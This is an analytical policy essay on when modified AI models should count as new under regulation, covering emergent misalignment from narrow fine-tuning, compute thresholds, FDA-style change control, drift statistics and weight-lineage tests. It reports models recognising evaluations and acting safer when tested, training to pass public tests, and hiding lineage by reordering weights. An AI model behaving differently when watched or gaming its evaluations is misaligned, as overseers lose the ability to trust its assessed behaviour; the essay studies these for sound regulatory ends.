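It is harder to say exactly how misaligned such models are. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned separately on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts on other subjects. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research finding that applying a different judge or cut-off to the same answers shifts such rates substantially, and that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers also disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Even so, repeated experiments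 leave little doubt that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change a large model's behaviour across many subjects.

The same paper notes that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, so that it refuses fewer harmful requests. A small amount of data can be enough to do this, even when the data is harmless.

### Comparison with one-third of the base

The figures for the first two modifications below are upper limits, because they are based on the assumption that the base model was trained on only a trillion tokens. The DeepSeek figures are shares of chip-hours.

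| Modification | Share of the base model's compute | Times larger it would have to be to reach one-third | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, trained on 1,000 reasoning examples | 0.0024% | 14,000 | AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50% |
| Fine-tuning on 5,400 examples of insecure code | 0.0005% | 60,000 | Consistent broad misalignment in 2 of 12 open models |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.6% | 9 | AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% |
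| R1-Zero and R1 together | 5.3% | 6 | Two reasoning models |

A rule that added up the compute used in every modification would not help much with changes like these. Developers could make about 14,000 changes the size of s1, or nine the size of R1-Zero, before the total passed a third of the base model's compute. Even the 15% threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed would not cover any modification in the table.

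A threshold low enough to catch s1 would also cover a lot of ordinary fine-tuning. For example, the billion-token fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model described earlier takes nearly three times the share that s1 took.

Adding up modifications is still useful against large training programmes cut into pieces. Cursor used several times its base model's compute to train each Composer model, although methods that need less compute were available. This suggests large amounts of training still achieve something that training on a few thousand examples can't, at least for a company competing with the leading models. A rule that combined the steps would catch a programme like that however the company divided it. The rule would miss a single change that takes little compute, because a developer wouldn't need to divide it.

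### Do repeated changes add up?

Adding up compute also assumes that each change builds on the ones before. Researchers have rarely tested this directly, and the available results are mixed.

Later training can largely cancel an earlier change. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that training on insecure code had made misaligned, and trained it further on secure code. After 35 small steps, using fewer than 150 examples, almost all the misaligned answers had disappeared. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the second round of training may have partly hidden the effects of the first instead of removing them. Measured by compute, both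 models would count as further from the original GPT-4o after the second round, even though their behaviour had moved back towards it.

Later training can also make an earlier problem worse. An internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, sometimes gave a particular kind of harmful advice without being asked. Wang and colleagues report that fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people amplified this behaviour. Training for one goal can also damage another skill. When DeepSeek trained a model to score well on an automated measure of helpfulness, the model's results on programming contests got worse as its helpfulness score rose.

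In one case, earlier steps may have made a later one more effective. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) describes training five small models with reinforcement learning within a 24-hour limit. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, became unstable when the researchers trained a large adapter, and its reward fell. Another, DeepScaleR-1.5B, improved almost steadily under the same conditions. It descends from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on data prepared for R1 and other developers had then trained with reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models and their rewards during training, but it fits Cursor's finding that part of the benefit of an early stage may appear only after a later one.

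A change in behaviour can also appear only after several steps that seem harmless. When Schreiber and Goldstein tested DeepSeek-V3.1 after 8 of 40 training steps, it had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task but showed no significant misalignment on other subjects. The misalignment appeared as training continued. If five developers had each carried out eight of these steps, the first could truthfully have reported no significant misalignment beyond coding, while a later one doing the same amount of similar training would have released a misaligned model. A real chain of developers might get a different result, because each would choose its own data and settings.

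None of these experiments covers the dozens of steps that some of the longer chains would need, but they show that the sum of the compute can overstate or understate how much a model has changed from its base.

### Changes that use no training compute

Developers can also improve a model's results without training it. Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 56.7% by changing only the program that ran it. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the program removed the stop marker and added the word "Wait", so the model continued and sometimes corrected a mistake. Other developers connect a model to tools such as a web browser, or to a program that finds relevant documents and adds them to the input. They can also write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before each user's request.

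Whether these count as changes to the model depends on where the model ends and the surrounding system begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent boundary between the two. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, while a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By this definition, tools, retrieval and system prompts change only the system. An adapter would naturally belong to the model, since it consists of trained parameters.

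This definition is fairly easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026) brought a model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on a standard set of school mathematics problems by training only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. Under the definition, this training changes the model, but connecting the model to a library of a million documents doesn't. As with other adapters, the small number of trained parameters is a poor guide to the compute used to train them.

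Companies already rely on this distinction in the EU. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that sold a chatbot platform under its own name, using GPT-4 with custom prompts and retrieval. The company concluded that it was not the provider of a general-purpose model, because it had not significantly changed the model's risk. The Swiss company Unique AI, whose customers build AI agents for financial work, reached a similar conclusion after taking legal advice. These are the companies' own assessments, but they fit the European Commission's view that modifying a model usually involves training it on more data.

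Changes to a system can still have legal consequences. The AI Act places separate duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. In China, a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components of the app had elicited the material from the model. But the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risk falls on the provider of a model. A company that adds powerful tools to somebody else's model doesn't take on that duty, and adding the tools wouldn't change the model's total training compute.

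### The case for a high threshold

The main argument for a high threshold is that most fine-tuning is harmless. If a small training run were enough to make a developer a provider, thousands of individuals and small companies would have to write documentation, and regulators would have to find the few dangerous models among the many harmless ones.

Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't separate dangerous changes from harmless ones either. Schreiber and Goldstein used the same kind of training run for the models they trained on insecure code and the copies they trained on secure code, so no compute threshold could distinguish between them.

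Changes that take little compute also often depend on work someone has already done. The s1 model learned from solutions generated by a Gemini model, and even with the extra reasoning time it scored slightly lower than that model on the 2024 AIME, 56.7% against 60%. A developer who copies or brings out an existing ability adds less new risk than one who creates a model stronger than any available. This argument is weaker for R1-Zero, which improved by trial and error without learning from a stronger model's solutions.

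The European Commission assumes that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. This seems reasonable for better mathematics scores, since any provider knows that others will fine-tune its model. It is less convincing for emergent misalignment, which surprised researchers at a leading AI company.

According to Endal and colleagues, participants in the public consultation pointed out that the one-third criterion might miss significant changes that use little compute, and the AI Office acknowledged this. The Commission could still act on such a change, but it would need evidence of what the modified model does, because judging by compute alone, almost nothing would seem to have changed.

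## Comparing each version with the last one assessed

To catch a large change that took little compute, a regulator has to compare the modified model's behaviour with that of an earlier version. If it always used the version immediately before, small changes in behaviour could add up unnoticed, just as small training runs can. American medical-device regulators avoid this by comparing a changed device with the last version they cleared, however many updates came in between.

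### How device regulators add up changes

Many medical devices reach the American market through a "510(k)" notification, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) before selling a modified version if the modification "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in its intended use.

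FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is nonbinding guidance, explains how this applies to a series of updates. After every change, the manufacturer should compare the device with the "original device", normally the one described in its most recently cleared 510(k). The manufacturer can make any number of changes without a new submission until their cumulative effect reaches the threshold. It should judge simultaneous changes both separately and together. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) sets the same rule for non-software changes, such as those to materials and labels.

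Suppose the cleared version of a heart monitor sounds an alarm within 10 seconds, and each of five updates adds one second. One second may not matter much, but the manufacturer has to judge the fifth update as a change from 10 seconds to 15.

This method measures how much a model differs from the last version assessed, so changes that have since been undone don't count. Similarly, the FDA says that a software change that only restores a device to its cleared specifications probably needs no new submission. A compute total, by contrast, rises with any further training, even training that undoes an earlier change.

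The manufacturer first assesses the risks of a change, then confirms its conclusion with routine tests. If the test results are unexpected, it has to reconsider that conclusion. But if its assessment found that the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it has to make a submission even if the test results are good. This applies even when the manufacturer thinks the change is an improvement.

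Manufacturers must document even the changes that need no submission, and FDA investigators can ask for the records. When a new 510(k) becomes necessary, it should describe earlier changes to anything the first 510(k) would have covered. Reviewers therefore learn about most of the series of changes, including those too small to report when the manufacturer made them.

The method has two weaknesses that would matter for AI models. The manufacturer decides whether a change is significant, and the agency admits that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "significant" differently. And although the method works for one company's successive updates, the guidance on non-software changes leaves open whether a company that alters another's device, without holding the 510(k) for it, needs one of its own.

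Device makers have also fought over how often they should have to report. In 2011, the FDA tried to update its 1997 guidance on changes. Companies claimed that the new text would increase submissions exponentially, and Congress withdrew it by legislation in 2012, according to Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes Related to Cleared* (2017). The agency did not replace the 1997 version until 2017. The European Commission could expect similar resistance if it asked thousands of companies that fine-tune models to report.

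### Approving a series of changes in advance

Medical device makers can now get some changes approved before they make them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, as amended in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can carry out the changes without another submission. The device must already be safe and effective without the changes, so a manufacturer can't get a poor product cleared by promising to improve it later.

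The plan has three parts, which agency staff explained in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). The manufacturer describes each planned change, explains how it will develop and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. The assessment must cover the changes together as well as separately. This addresses splitting because the manufacturer has to consider the combined impact before making the first change. If a later version fails the plan's performance criteria, the manufacturer must follow the ordinary rules and will usually need a new submission. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it must also have the plan approved again for the new version.

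The statute closes one way for a series of changes to escape review. A manufacturer seeking clearance for a new device has to show that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has been changed under a plan, the statute allows a comparison only with the version cleared or approved before the planned changes. Otherwise, the manufacturer could make more changes, claim equivalence to the already changed version, and move further from anything the FDA had examined directly.

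These plans are optional, and most of those the FDA has reviewed are for devices that use machine learning. The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The idea is spreading to other countries. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised its own document on such plans for device software, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

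A change plan would suit the company in the earlier example, which trains a model in five steps and decides on each step after testing the last. An advance ruling based on the company's intentions would lapse whenever those intentions changed. A change plan could instead set limits on the result. For example, it could allow any further training on code and mathematics as long as the model's score on a test of cyber-attack skills stayed within five points of the assessed version's score. The company could then change its data or method after every version without asking again.

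Limits would be harder to write for general-purpose models than for medical devices. A program that looks for tumours on scans has one task, which usually has a right answer. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, too many for anyone to set a performance limit for each. A plan could still cover the few abilities that worry regulators most, such as helping to make biological weapons.

### Foreseen changes under the AI Act

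The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These rules don't apply to the general-purpose models inside such systems. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules until late 2027 or 2028.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial under Article 43(4) if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

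CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, shows that this comparison can be hard to apply. In its main example, a retailer buys a system assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would count as one if the retailer only retrained the system periodically on the last twelve months of applications, which may shift its accuracy slightly for some demographic groups.

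Several such retrainings could add up to a large shift. The Act's wording supports a comparison with the initial assessment, because the provider had to foresee the change in that assessment. But Article 3(23) refers to "a change", and the guidelines on general-purpose models similarly refer to "the modification", so a provider could argue that it only has to consider each retraining separately.

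CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification. It wants most routine updates to stay outside the regime and warns that the check would add to companies' costs. A periodic check would be cheaper than the FDA's method, which repeats the comparison at every change, but a system could stay on the market for months after its updates had added up to a substantial modification.

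Providers also have some control over what counts as foreseen because, as CERRE points out, they can choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. If an assessor accepted a vague list of future improvements, the provider might never need another assessment. Requiring a test method and performance criteria for each planned change, as the FDA does, is a better safeguard than accepting a general description.

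Even a well-written plan can miss effects on other products. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk. A second uses the estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. The first system's vendor updates it within an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems haven't changed, but they now receive estimates unlike those their vendors tested them on, so they may perform worse.

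Most general-purpose models have no assessed version to compare later ones with, because the Act requires a risk assessment only for systemic-risk models. A regulator could instead compare later versions with the one the original provider released. This would let the regulator find out how much they had changed, although nobody would have established that the original version was safe.

### Developers' own triggers

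Some AI companies have set their own rules for when accumulated changes require a new assessment. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would fully assess a model for dangerous abilities if it was notably more capable than the last model fully assessed. One trigger was a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method achieves the same result with half the operations, each operation counts double. The other trigger was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

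A fourfold rise is much larger than the EU's one-third criterion allows in one step. But the increases compound, so if methods stay the same, a chain of one-third steps would reach Anthropic's trigger at the fifth step and Google DeepMind's at the seventh.

The limits on fine-tuning time cover changes that use little compute. They don't depend on how much any one change achieved, so a developer can't avoid them by making each change smaller. But they are slow, since a half-hour fine-tuning run could alter a model considerably on the first day of a six-month period. Voluntary triggers are also weak because the developer can rewrite them, and both companies have since replaced these versions of their policies.

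The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, relies more on judgement. A signatory with a systemic-risk model gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include material changes in the model's abilities through further training, access to new tools, or more computation when the model runs. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's abilities haven't changed.

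A provider can't easily avoid this duty by splitting a change into small updates, because it has to judge each update against the same explanation. If it reported that a model can't give useful help with a cyber-attack, it has to ask after the fifth update whether that is still true. But the provider makes that judgement itself, and the duty doesn't apply to a downstream modifier who stays below the one-third criterion.

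### Classifying a modified model by its behaviour

A rule based on behaviour could cover downstream modifiers too. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, proposed treating a modified model as new if its behaviour differed enough from the original's. This is close to the test in the Commission's guidelines, which is whether a change is significant, with compute as only an indication of that.

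Sun and colleagues describe a framework by Burden and colleagues (2025) for deciding whether a model is general-purpose by measuring abilities such as attention and search, comprehension, learning and abstraction, and logical reasoning. A regulator could apply the same measurements before and after a modification.

For chains, the main advantage of such a rule is that the regulator would have to test only the first and last models. It wouldn't have to know how many developers had worked on the model, whether they knew each other, how much compute they used or in what order they merged their versions. This would remove many of the difficulties with lineage and missing records, although the regulator would still have to find the last model and identify the right one to compare it with.

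In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold and adding a second test, an approach they call "compute and consequence scanning". A modifier would normally become a provider if it used more than a third of the original compute, or if a structured review of the consequences of its change revealed major new risks. The scan draws on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists what could go wrong and rates how severe, how frequent and how easy to detect each failure would be.

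Hacker and Holweg first considered two simpler rules. Regulators could treat all fine-tuning as potentially substantial until thorough tests showed that the risks hadn't changed, but many small companies couldn't carry out such tests. Regulators could instead rely on compute alone, which is easy to apply but misses small training runs with large effects. Hacker and Holweg think a compute threshold as high as one-third is justifiable if a scan backs it up.

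In Hacker and Holweg's examples of the scan, a company that fine-tunes a model on its own well-chosen industrial data would usually raise no major concern. A company that fine-tunes on news reports might, because the model could learn to accuse real people of crimes they didn't commit. They would make the second company a provider even if it used little compute. Under their proposal, a significant change in any risk relevant to the Act would bring a provider's basic duties, but the additional duties for systemic-risk models would apply only if the change affected systemic risk.

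The news example suggests that the scan could cover many companies. A local newspaper that fine-tuned a model on its own archive would apparently become a provider and have to write a copyright policy and a training summary. These duties wouldn't do much to stop the model from making false accusations. The scan seems more useful for systemic risks, where the duties include testing the model.

A scan also depends on somebody foreseeing the danger. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects, as a reason not to exempt small datasets automatically. But before researchers found this effect, a company looking at a few thousand examples of bad advice on car maintenance would probably have considered only risks related to cars, and wouldn't have expected malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Tests of the finished model could reveal such a change even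 if nobody had predicted it.

A scan might also miss a chain of small changes. If five modifiers each considered only their own step, all five could truthfully report no major new risk. To catch the chain, they would have to scan the whole difference from the base model, including other people's changes. Hacker and Holweg praised the AI Office's draft rule on combined compute because it would stop companies from avoiding systemic-risk duties by dividing development among several actors. The Commission left that rule out of the final guidelines, so the compute half of Hacker and Holweg's test no longer prevents this.

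### Small changes can hide in the noise

Test scores vary by chance, and this gives small steps another way to escape notice. Suppose a regulator measures a dangerous ability with 1,000 questions, and the assessed version answers about half of them correctly. The regulator tests each later version on a fresh random set of 1,000 questions. With two independent tests like these, the difference between the scores is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if it is larger than:

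1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044

That is 4.4 percentage points. A developer now releases three versions, each scoring two points higher than the last.

| Version | Score | Gain over the version before | Gain over the assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed version | 50% | – | – |
| First update | 52% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second update | 54% | 2 points | 4 points |
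| Third update | 56% | 2 points | 6 points (significant) |

If the regulator compares each version with its predecessor, the gain is always two points and never significant, even if the score eventually reaches 90%. The third update does count as significant if the regulator instead compares it with the last version assessed.

Real scores wouldn't rise so evenly. If the true improvement were two points, the measured difference would exceed 4.4 points about one time in seven. With a true improvement of six points, this would happen about three times in four, and with ten points almost always. A fixed reference therefore makes the drift easier to detect with each further step, though the regulator may not notice it at the third update.

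The regulator can also use a more sensitive test. If both versions answer the same 1,000 questions, it can ignore those on which they do equally well and look only at the rest. Suppose the new version gets 60 questions right that the old one got wrong, and 40 wrong that the old one got right. The score has again risen by two points. To see whether this is significant, the regulator divides the net gain by the square root of the number of questions on which the result changed:

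(60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0

The paired result is just above the significance threshold of 1.96, so the paired test detects a step that two independent tests would usually miss. It works best when the versions give similar answers. If the new version had gained 110 correct answers and lost 90, the net gain would be the same but the result would be only 1.41. Without pairing, the regulator would need about 4,800 questions in each test to make a two-point difference significant.

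A fixed reference is still needed with better tests, because a developer can take smaller steps. A version that gains 30 questions and loses 20 has improved by one point, and its paired result is 1.41, which is not significant. After three such steps affecting different questions, the model has gained 90 and lost 60 compared with the assessed version, and the result is 2.45, which is significant.

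Statistical significance is also the wrong threshold for legal duties. With enough questions, a regulator could detect a change far too small to matter. A better rule would limit the size of the change, say to five points, and require the developer to show that the model was still within that limit. In the first example, a measured gain of two points on independent tests is consistent with a true change of −2.4 to +6.4 points, so the developer would need more questions or a paired test to rule out a rise of more than five. Testing too little would then make it harder for the developer to show compliance, instead of helping a small change go unnoticed.

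This comparison is possible only if somebody has kept the reference version. Anyone can store a copy of an open model. A company that offers a model only as an online service may retire old versions, so a regulator would have to require the company to keep the weights, or at least the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Hacker and Holweg see another benefit in keeping the base version, because testing it can show whether a harmful output came from the original model or a later change.

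### What testing costs and what it misses

Small companies would object to the cost, and Hacker and Holweg agree that case-by-case testing would be particularly hard on businesses that only fine-tune a model. Running a standard test takes little computation. At an estimated two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to process 1,000 question-and-answer pairs of 1,000 tokens per pair. The billion-token fine-tuning run described earlier took 3,000 times as much. It costs more to design good tests, interpret the results and, for subjects such as biological weapons, pay experts.

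Testing at the 95% level also produces false alarms, because one comparison in twenty comes out significant even if nothing has changed. A company that tested 20 separate behaviours after each update would have to investigate, on average, one false alarm per harmless update. Regulators could reduce the number of false alarms by demanding stronger evidence for each behaviour or by repeating the test before acting, but either would make real changes somewhat harder to detect.

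Hacker and Holweg propose that companies test base and modified models jointly, and that small firms have simplified ways to comply. The original provider might publish its tests and results, so that a modifier only has to rerun them. CERRE explains that EU product law also limits retesting, since a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a substantial modification didn't affect. That works for a machine with a new motor, but it is risky for a language model, because training on one subject can change its behaviour on others, and nobody can be sure in advance which tests are safe to skip.

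A comparison can only reveal changes in what the tests measure. If a chain of modifications gradually made a model better at planning cyber-attacks, a test of chemistry knowledge would not detect it. An average score can also hide changes, for example if a model gets ten points better at one dangerous task and ten points worse at another. Regulators should therefore compare results for each ability separately and add new tests as they learn about new risks. They also need to run each new test on the reference version.

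Developers may also train their models to pass the tests, deliberately or not. If the questions are public, they can end up in the training data, and a model could learn to refuse those particular requests while still helping with similar ones. Its test results would stay close to the reference version's even as its behaviour outside the tests changed. Keeping some questions secret would help, but small developers would then depend on the regulator or an approved laboratory to run the tests.

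A model may behave differently because it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If the assessed version answered naturally and a later one had learned to be careful whenever it suspected a test, the later version could look safer than it was. Testers can make their questions resemble ordinary requests, or compare how the two versions respond to samples of real use. They can also fine-tune a copy of each version to perform as well as possible on the dangerous task, which makes it harder for a model to hide an ability. This takes more skill and compute than asking 1,000 questions.

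## Who could see the chain

A regulator has to know that the steps behind a model took place before it can add them up or compare the model with an earlier version. Banking law relies on the bank for this information, because the bank handles the customer's cash and must report large amounts. By contrast, no company handles every step of a model's history. Cloud companies, fine-tuning services, model hubs and original developers each see part of that history, and most of them have no legal duty to record what they see.

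### What each company can see

A cloud company knows who rented its chips, how many and for how long, but usually not what the customer ran on them. In the earlier example of a company that releases five versions, each version takes about 2.7 million chip-hours on A100s running at 40% of their peak speed. The cloud company could work out from the invoice that the customer used at most 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is what the chips could do at full speed. But the invoice would look the same if the customer had trained a new model from scratch or run a chatbot for three months. If the customer rented from a different cloud company for each version, or owned its chips, no cloud company could see the whole series.

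A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can see much more, because it runs the training. It has the starting weights, the customer's examples and the number of passes through them, so it can calculate the compute used. If a customer fine-tunes the same model five times, the service can add up all five runs. It can't see changes made elsewhere. If a customer uploads an open model that has already been modified, the service gets the weights but no record of how they were changed.

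Model hubs rely on what uploaders choose to declare. The original developer of an open model may know little more than how often people downloaded it. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) describe modifiers as numerous and spread across the world, ranging from individuals to large corporations. They think original developers are unlikely to predict the risks of every modification. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to judge what their own changes do.

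The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which must include the compute used for training and which the Commission can ask to see. But the Act exempts providers of open-source models from this unless the model poses systemic risk, so there may be no official compute figure for the base of a chain. A modifier who stays within the one-third criterion doesn't have to record anything. The Act has no equivalent duty for cloud companies, hubs or fine-tuning services, except where a developer fine-tunes its own model for customers and the Commission attributes the changes to the developer.

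California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer near the threshold needs to keep its own running total. The law doesn't require cloud companies or model hubs to keep one. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but President Trump revoked the order before the department issued a final rule.

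### Declared parents on Hugging Face

The best public evidence about chains comes from Hugging Face, the largest model hub. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the descriptions of all 1.86 million models on the site. Uploaders can tag a model with the name of the one they started from, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contained 147 models over five generations. Thirteen of the IBM model's 18 direct descendants were quantised copies, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own.

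Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a parent model and a child model when they counted only fine-tuning. Their counts of longer sequences imply that 40,922 of the children (21%) came from a parent that was itself fine-tuned, and that 10,965 (6%) were at least three steps from the base model. Some trees were nearly 40 generations deep, but those generations include quantised copies and merges, which take almost no training.

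Short chains are therefore common on the hub, and a short chain that starts from a large enough base can pass 10^25 FLOP. Users download models with longer histories less often. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation.

The documentation is thin. About 67% of the models had a model card, the page where developers describe a model, and half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. Models with declared relatives almost always had a card, though some cards were only a few characters long, and a child's card was on average about half the length of its parent's. The metadata fields that Laufer and colleagues describe include the licence, language, task and upload date, but not training compute. *Economies of Open Intelligence* relied on four recruits to read model pages by hand, partly to establish whether each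 model came from another.

These figures depend on what uploaders declared, and Laufer and colleagues give no estimate of how many parent models went undeclared. Cursor's first announcement of Composer 2 left out its parent, Kimi, so even a well-known product can lack a declared parent. A company that offers its model only through its own service also has no reason to upload anything to a hub.

### A statistical test of shared origin

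If a developer doesn't declare a parent model, the weights may still reveal one. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the random numbers that every new model starts with.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small processing elements called hidden units. Their order has no effect on what the model does, as long as the connections move with them. Which unit ends up in which position is an accident of the random starting numbers, so two models trained from separate starts have unrelated orders. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place. The test looks for this shared order:

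1. Take the same layer from both models, and describe each hidden unit by its row of weights.
2. Measure how similar every unit in the first model is to every unit in the second.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity.
4. Check whether the paired units have the same positions, using a rank correlation.
5. Convert the correlation into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models had separate starts.
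6. Repeat this for every layer and combine the results.

The correlation in the fourth step is:

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of hidden units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. If the first three of five units match and the last two have swapped places, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. For unrelated models, r is around zero.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama. The two training steps after Llama 2 used 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% as many as Llama 2's own training. The test therefore connected the ends of a real two-step chain in which the added training exceeded one-third of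 the base model's by token count. In a separate experiment on larger models, the researchers confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral descended from Llama 2.

Anyone who reorders the hidden units after fine-tuning can defeat this version of the test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust test. In many models, each layer has two sets of weights that must list the units in the same order, because the layer multiplies their outputs unit by unit. The new test pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Reordering the units changes both pairings in the same way, so it no longer hides the relationship between the models.

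This version of the test has no exact mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between zero and one, as valid p-values should be. It also works on models of different sizes. The researchers tried to hide a relationship between two models by retraining one model's layers from scratch, one at a time, and the test still detected it. They acknowledge that they can't list every possible way to hide a relationship. By definition, neither version detects distillation, because the new model starts from its own random weights.

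### Finding the order of the steps

A shared origin doesn't show which of two models came first, or whether they are parent and child or siblings. This matters because a model's compute total should include the compute of its ancestors but not of its siblings, such as Cursor's two Composer models.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to work out which of two models is the parent. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same parent for different purposes, and each moves the weights equally far in unrelated directions. The three models then form a right-angled triangle with the parent at the right angle. The directions from the parent to its two children are 90 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0, while the directions from either child to the parent and the sibling are only 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71. The model with the lower cosine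 is probably the parent.

The researchers tested this method on 176 language models from 16 families. It identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of comparisons that used one extra model, and in 99.4% of pairs when they averaged over all the available relatives. They also made five chains, each with three successive rounds of fine-tuning, and recovered the order of all five, knowing which model was the base. Telling a parent and child from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

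The signal weakens when one model has changed much less than the model used for comparison, which could be a problem if a developer splits its training into small steps. Li and colleagues didn't test the method against deliberate tampering. The method compares weights position by position, so reordering the units would probably disrupt it unless the regulator realigned them first. For merged models, the method can usually show that the merge came after the common base, but not which models were merged.

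### Tests that need only the model's answers

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers won't normally let outsiders inspect them. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) therefore compares models by their mistakes. It selects multiple-choice questions on which the source model consistently picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely picks, then puts 40 of them to the suspected descendant and counts how often the answers match. Across 770 pairs of models, this method identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

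A false-alarm rate of 1% is low for one comparison, but a regulator that doesn't know which ancestor to look for may need to make many. Comparing a suspect model with 100 unrelated models would produce one false match on average. Zhang and colleagues say the method should not be the sole basis for enforcement. They also assumed that the company being tested wasn't trying to evade the method. A company that knew where the questions came from could train its model to answer them differently.

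Results also vary with how the model is presented to users. Li and colleagues tried an older method, which checks how often two models choose the same next word. It found 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same method, it found only 19% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. They attribute this largely to differences in format, because they gave many source models plain text but reached the suspect models through chat templates, which wrap each question in extra markers. When they used plain text for both, the older method ranked the pairs slightly better than *Stemma*. A regulator testing a commercial chatbot often can't choose the format.

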